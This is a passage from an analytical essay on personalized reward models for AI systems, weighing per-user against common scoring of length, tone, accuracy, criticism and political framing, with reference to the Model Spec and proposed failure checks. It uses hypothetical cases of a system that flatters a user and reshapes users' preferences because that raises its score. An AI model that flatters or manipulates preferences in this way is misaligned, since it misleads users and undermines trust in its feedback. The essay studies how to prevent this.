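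This suggests scoring answers by the preferences that a user would endorse after learning how they arose. Suppose the developer tells Nadia that the system praised all ten chapters regardless of their quality, because praise raised its score. She may well disown her new taste. If she does, flattery loses by 6 to 4, as it did in the first week. The developer could give Omar an equally unfavorable account, since the system may have given him hints only because hints eventually scored well. But he can still solve the equations, so he has little reason to disown his preference. Nadia enjoyed the praise partly because she thought it was about her chapters, and the developer's account undermines that belief.

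This is the only index considered here that can favor honesty for Nadia and hints for Omar. It goes further than telling a user that a claim is false, because it also involves telling her what caused her taste. It favors honesty for Nadia only if she disowns more than four fifths of the change. At exactly four fifths, both kinds of comment score 0.5 a week and tie at 5 points. If she disowns less, flattery scores higher.

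The system has already changed the person who does the endorsing. Bob might learn exactly how he became a conspiracy theorist and be grateful that the system showed him the truth. Other people might disown good preferences because of where they came from. For example, a man who learned to love jazz to impress a girlfriend may be embarrassed about the reason, but that doesn't make it a mistake to play him jazz.

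Endorsement is also hard to measure. A developer can either ask Nadia whether she endorses the change after it has happened or predict her answer beforehand, and a prediction based on her ordinary ratings would be a guess. If the developer trains the system on her endorsements and also lets it write the explanation of how her taste arose, the system is rewarded for writing an explanation that wins her over. Someone else would have to write the explanation and keep it out of the training.

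The developer could instead ask users in advance how they want their preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to represent what people want their future preferences to be, and suggest extending it so that a reward function can evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Nadia could then say in the first week that she wants to get better at taking criticism and doesn't want to become dependent on praise. This would permit some changes that freezing her taste rules out. It would work less well for Omar, who at that point finds hints tiresome and has no idea what it is like to enjoy algebra. If he were asked then whether he wanted to come to prefer hints, he might say no.

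## Deciding which qualities to score per user and which to hold in common

Deciding which of Nadia's preferences to count, perhaps the ones she would endorse after learning how they arose, doesn't settle whether the system should produce what they favor. If the argument from color works, it shows that an answer can be good for Ana without being good for Ben, which is a claim about what quality is. To get a training target, the developer also needs the premise that a system should produce the answer that is best for the person who asked, by that person's own standard. The case of Norm and Norma neither supports nor undermines this premise.

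A paint manufacturer could accept Cohen's view of color and still mix her greens to the Standard Observer of 1931. She can't make a separate paint for each customer, and people who share a kitchen need one paint for its walls. A relationalist about AI answers might reject a per-user target for similar reasons. She may have too few ratings from each person, or worry about people whom an answer affects but who never rate it. She may also think it bad for people to get everything they favor. She can then consistently say that flattery is good for Carla and refuse to build a system that supplies it.

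A developer could train a reward model on each user's own ratings of explanations without believing that a user's liking an explanation makes it good. She may believe in one correct standard for explanations and still use these ratings because they are cheap to collect and people usually know whether they have understood something. Or she may use them out of respect, because she thinks people are entitled to clumsy explanations if they like them, just as a librarian may lend a novel she thinks is bad to everyone who asks for it.

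Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, make a case for personalization that doesn't depend on a theory of quality either. They argue that it could give users more control, respect values that developers don't share, and serve speakers of neglected dialects. They don't claim that users would endorse the results on reflection. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that personalization doesn't settle the moral questions, which become questions about when to personalize. They consider it beneficial to tailor science explanations to a student's level, but potentially harmful to support misinformation because a user believes it.

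### Four questions about each quality

An answer can be too long, rude and wrong all at once, so a developer should decide about each quality separately. The earlier difficulties with per-user targets suggest four questions:

1. Does the user's preference stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?
2. Is there no independent standard by which the preference could be mistaken?
3. Does the user bear the consequences of getting what she prefers?
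4. Did the preference form without the system's influence?

If the answer to all four is yes, a developer who overrides the preference is probably substituting her own taste, or her raters' taste, for the user's. This is a strong reason to score the quality per user, although it concerns how to treat people and doesn't follow from what quality is.

If the answer to any of the questions is no, the remedy depends on which question it is. If a preference is unstable, a personal score mostly fits noise, and a pooled score will predict the user's choices about as well. If there is an independent standard, the developer should apply it to everyone.

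If other people bear the consequences, they need some say. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system by Bakker and colleagues that can help when a group has to share an answer. The system predicts which outputs each person would prefer, then combines the predictions to rank the outputs by how well they suit the group as a whole. Someone still has to choose the rule for combining them, which is called a social welfare function.

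If the system has influenced a user's preference, the developer should look for evidence beyond her recent ratings, such as her earlier choices or a setting she picked deliberately.

### Length, tone, accuracy, criticism and politics

The table applies the questions to five qualities. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured the stability of most of these preferences or how much AI systems influence them.

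| Quality | Stable? | No independent standard? | User bears the consequences? | Free of the system's influence? | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Probably | Yes, if nothing necessary is missing | Usually | Mostly | Per user |
| Tone | Unclear | Yes, if it implies nothing false | Only if nobody else reads it | Doubtful for warmth and praise | Per user, for answers only the user reads |
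| Factual accuracy | Irrelevant | No | Often not | Irrelevant | In common |
| Criticism of the user's work | Unclear | No for flaws, yes for manner | Mostly | Doubtful | Flaws in common, manner per user |
| Political framing | Probably | No for facts, yes for values | No | Doubtful | In common, unless the user asks for a perspective |

Length is the easiest quality to score per user, but doing so is still a guess, because Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from modeling users individually. If users' tastes in length turn out to be unstable, the developer can go back to a pooled score and lose little. She should check separately for omissions, such as a missing warning in Ana's short router instructions.

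Tone is harder to classify, because people often ask a system to write to somebody else. A user's taste can determine the tone of an explanation that only she will read, but the tone of a condolence letter also has to suit the bereaved colleague who receives it. Kirk and colleagues list emotional connection among the benefits of personalization, and pair it with the risk that people will befriend a system and tell it too much. A system that gets high scores for warmth may therefore change how much warmth the user wants. Tone can also imply a factual claim. If a user describes a mole that has changed shape and the system soothingly tells her not to worry, she will reasonably conclude that the mole is harmless.

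A developer can apply the same standard of accuracy to everyone even when the correct answer differs between users. Kirk and colleagues mention legal answers that depend on where users live and medical summaries that take account of their medical history. Two tenants in different countries, for example, may need different answers about how much notice a landlord must give. The developer should judge each answer by the law that applies to that tenant, even if the tenant would prefer a different answer.

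Criticism of a user's work needs two scores. For the student with the invalid argument, the common score should measure whether the comments mention the flaw. The per-user score can measure whether their bluntness and the number of small points suit her taste. She can ask for comments on the wording alone, but the developer shouldn't infer this request from her ratings, because a student who wants narrower comments and a student who wants praise may both give a thumbs-down to the same honest paragraph.

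There is a case for holding political framing in common, because voters act on what they read and everyone lives with the result. One slanted summary makes almost no difference, but millions of them might. Kirk and colleagues also worry that personalized systems will divide people into groups that seldom meet an opposing view. Personal scoring still has some appeal, since people's party loyalties may well be steadier than their tastes in length, and whether liberty matters more than equality can't be looked up.

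Readers are free to buy partisan newspapers, which is a good reason to let people ask for a partisan summary. But someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows that it is partisan. If a system infers a user's politics from her ratings and slants its summaries to match, she may think she is reading the plain facts.

### Adding the scores or setting requirements

After sorting the qualities, the developer still has to combine a common score c with a personal score r_u. One way is to add them:

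R(x,y) = λ · c(x,y) + r_u(x,y),

where λ is the weight of the common score. The other is to set minimum requirements for the common qualities, discard every answer that fails one, and rank the rest by r_u.

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller and the system writes two answers, each containing ten factual claims. The common score is the share of claims that are correct, and λ is 4. The first answer is entirely correct, but she finds its style stiff. The second gives the wrong dose but is otherwise correct, and she prefers its style by 0.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that mild preference would lead her to choose the second answer 62 percent of the time.

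| | Common score × 4 | Personal score | Sum | Passes the dose requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, stiff style | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Wrong dose, preferred style | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 | No |

The sum favors the answer with the wrong dose. Any λ above 5 would reverse the result for this user, but for a user who prefers the second style by 3 points, λ would have to be above 30. A weight that large leaves little personalization. It also means that if the automated checker misjudges c by 0.02, the total changes by 0.6 points, which is more than the first user's preference.

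Penalizing a wrong dose more heavily than a wrong date would help, but a strong enough taste could still outweigh the penalty, since Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. The developer could cap the personal scores. If they can differ by at most 1 point and a serious error always subtracts 2 points, no taste can compensate for a serious error that the checker finds. The sum then has nearly the same effect as a requirement.

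If every dose must match the package leaflet, the second answer is rejected whatever the user thinks of its style. But this protection depends on how reliably the checker catches wrong doses. Suppose the system writes twenty answers, five of them wrong, and the checker misses each wrong answer independently 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the developer picked at random among the answers that pass, about 3 percent of the final answers would be wrong. If the user likes the wrong answers best because they confirm something she already believes, picking by her personal score gives her a wrong answer 41 percent of the time.

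Requirements also handle matters of degree poorly. A barely adequate explanation and a superb one both pass, so a trivial difference in tone could decide between them. And if no answer passes, the developer needs a fallback, such as having the system admit that it isn't sure. It therefore seems best to use requirements for definite errors and a sum for qualities like thoroughness, where a small loss can be worth a large gain in what the user likes.

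A limited search found no study that compares the two designs with real users. But the benchmark by Ma and colleagues is relevant to the personal half of the second design, because both answers in each pair are fairly good and only one covers what the user wanted. Five models fine-tuned for personalization chose correctly between 49 and 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and subject. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model given no user history, chose correctly at least 72 percent of the time in every subject. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalized models, because some of them can learn from many questions per user and this dataset has only one. Still, once a developer has excluded the bad answers, per-user scores may add little to the choice among the good ones.

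### Three tiers and the Model Spec

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalization. The first tier is law, which rules out content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide for everyone. Each developer then adds its own limits, and users can personalize whatever remains. Neither developers nor users can override a limit from a higher tier. These limits are therefore requirements, and a high score on other qualities can't make up for breaking one.

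Kirk and colleagues give reading level, style and what the system remembers as examples of things users could control freely, because these make the system more useful and create few risks for others. The four questions give the same result for length and most matters of tone. The proposal settles much less about politics, where one developer might let users align a system with the far left or the far right and another might permit only centrist positions. It also barely covers errors that are legal and harm only the person who believes them. It is mainly about who may set a limit, whereas the four questions are about whether there is a good reason for one.

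The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, comes closer to sorting qualities one by one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels of instruction since September 2025, from highest priority to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone and style as guidelines, so a model may adapt them to hints in what a user writes. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults at the user level, so only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI's reason is that a change in factual stance should be visible to the user and not happen through gradual drift.

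Thumbs-up ratings are hints of this kind. A user who gives them to slanted answers hasn't instructed the system to slant its answers. So if a developer applied OpenAI's distinction to rewards, a per-user score learned from ratings could govern length and tone but not accuracy or political slant. (OpenAI doesn't apply it this way itself, and says the Spec describes intended behavior and leaves the training method open.)

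OpenAI went further on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new edition of its Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style because style should follow each user's preferences. Models must still approach questions objectively, and shouldn't assume a user wants a slanted answer because they think she would like to hear it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example in which a user who once said, "I'm a committed Democrat," later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives what supporters and critics of the decision say, while the bad one complains about the court's conservative majority. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI doesn't want users to have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer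 without personalization.

The Spec and the four questions differ over explicit requests. Under the four questions, a false statement is inaccurate whatever the user prefers. Under OpenAI's account from March, a user can override the default of truthfulness by saying so. The difference hardly matters if she wants a one-sided speech for a debating club, since she knows what she is getting. It matters more if the singer who was flat asks the system to tell her she was in tune. Her explicit request makes the reassurance less deceptive, but also less effective as long as she remembers making it.

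In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, OpenAI says it doesn't want a model to optimize for immediate approval or to privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision. This would rule out silently giving the student whatever criticism her better-informed self would choose.

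The new edition also covers a user who has told the system to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the system checks whether she wants to make an exception, and orders the cake if she does. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. His objection is reasonable, since she can override the rule on the same impulse she wanted help resisting. But a firmer rule would require the system to refuse a clear request from the person it works for, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons.

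Anthropic's constitution is the other well-known document of this kind. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as written principles that guide how the company's models behave and make the values behind them more transparent. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the new edition has widened the difference. A developer who relies on character trusts the model to see when a user needs bluntness and when tact, which could work better than any fixed sorting of qualities. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a flattering answer was a failure, because they would have no rule about flattery to compare it with.

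None of these documents shows how the models behave. CNA reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

### Who sets the common requirements

A supporter of wider personalization could say that the four questions favor the developer too much, because doubt about any of them leads to using the common score, which reflects the judgments of particular people. Kirk and colleagues write of a "tyranny of the crowdworker." In one project they mention, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about twenty workers supplied 80 percent. They regard this as developers personalizing the system to a few paid raters instead of to its users. Their later paper gives the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, which prioritized Western and American references when asked what a wedding looks like.

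Color relationalism supports a good argument against treating a pooled score as neutral. For the description of a wedding, the argument suggests that users should get what they favor unless the developer can show a reason against it. It has much less force for the dose of a painkiller, because the contractors who check the answer, however few, compare it with the leaflet, which doesn't depend on their taste.

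Personalization also requires some work from users. Kirk and colleagues point out that people whom the defaults serve badly may have to give the most feedback before a system suits them, and that this feedback is unpaid labor for the developer. Better common defaults would help those people sooner than a personal score that needs hundreds of their ratings.

Some requirements have to be held in common, though, and somebody has to write them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. But OpenAI made the changes itself, so it treated the public's views as advice. On Coyne's account, a representative group could have had authority over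 the result.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different judges. It would be unreasonable for people with no medical training to judge medical answers, but when a community sets its norms, every member's view matters. They also want researchers to state the limits of acceptable disagreement openly, because a limit hidden in an average is hard to find or contest. In their example, one person may label a picture "painting" and another "bird", but neither should label it "cat".

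The worry is greatest where a developer claims an independent standard that doesn't exist. A fairly simple test would be whether she can name the standard and let the user check it. She can point to the leaflet for the dose, and to the factors of 1,681 for the proof about primes. If she can only say that her raters liked a different answer, she has found a disagreement and should not call it an error.

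A developer who calls a quality "style" has in effect already decided that users may choose it. In the new edition of its Spec, OpenAI removed passages that told models to love humanity and be curious, and described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

### Checks for failure

Since so many answers to the four questions are guesses, the developer needs ways to find out that she guessed wrong.

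The developer can test whether a personal score captures anything specific to its user by using one user's model to predict another user's choices. If Ben's model predicts Ana's choices between short and long answers as well as Ana's own does, the models have learned only what the two users have in common, and a pooled score would do. Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison and found a large difference for made-up users but none for real ones. The developer should run it separately for each quality, using pairs on similar topics. Otherwise, Ana's model might do better only because it was trained on more questions about cooking.

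She also needs many users. If a model predicts 68 percent of 200 choices correctly, chance makes that figure uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a small advantage for one user could be due to chance. With 500 such users, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 0.15 points. A clear difference would show that Ana's taste is particular to her, but not that the system should satisfy it, because a model could also pass the test by learning which errors Ana likes.

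Test questions with known right answers can detect that problem. Fleisig and colleagues mention researchers who test raters with items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, and a developer can test a reward model in the same way. The developer pairs a correct answer in a style the user dislikes with a wrong answer in a style the user loves, and counts how often the combined score favors the wrong one. Some questions should include a true claim by the user, so that a model can't pass by always contradicting the user.

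The average failure rate can hide a problem that affects only a few users. If the reward model fails 40 percent of the probes for one user in twenty and none for the others, it fails only 2 percent overall. Passing a small number of probes is also weak evidence, since a model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 probes in a test. If the failures are concentrated among users with strong tastes, the developer has probably added a shared quality into the total score, where those tastes can outweigh it, instead of requiring it.

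For political framing, she can have the system answer the same question with and without the information that the user is a Democrat. She can then ask people of several political views to compare the unlabeled answers. If they can tell which is which, and the user never requested a slant, the system has failed by OpenAI's standard.

The last check is to repeat the ratings after a period without the system. The developer recruits users who have been getting the system's comments on their writing for some months, and asks them to choose between praise and honest criticism in twenty pairs of answers. She picks half of them at random to stop using the system for a month, then has everyone choose again. Suppose both groups chose praise 14 times on average at first. Those who kept using the system now choose it 13 times, and those who stopped choose it 9 times. The first group's drop of one shows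 roughly how much choices change without a break, so about four of the five lost choices in the second group are probably due to the break. Using the system was apparently sustaining part of the preference for praise that the system was rewarded for satisfying.

The developer could then stop fitting the personal score to ratings from regular use, or let users set how much criticism they want. But a drop in a preference shows influence without showing that the influence was bad, since Omar's liking for hints might also fade after a month away from algebra. People who agree to give up the system for a month may also be the ones who depend on it least. And if their preferences stay the same, the system may already have changed them permanently, as it did Bob's.
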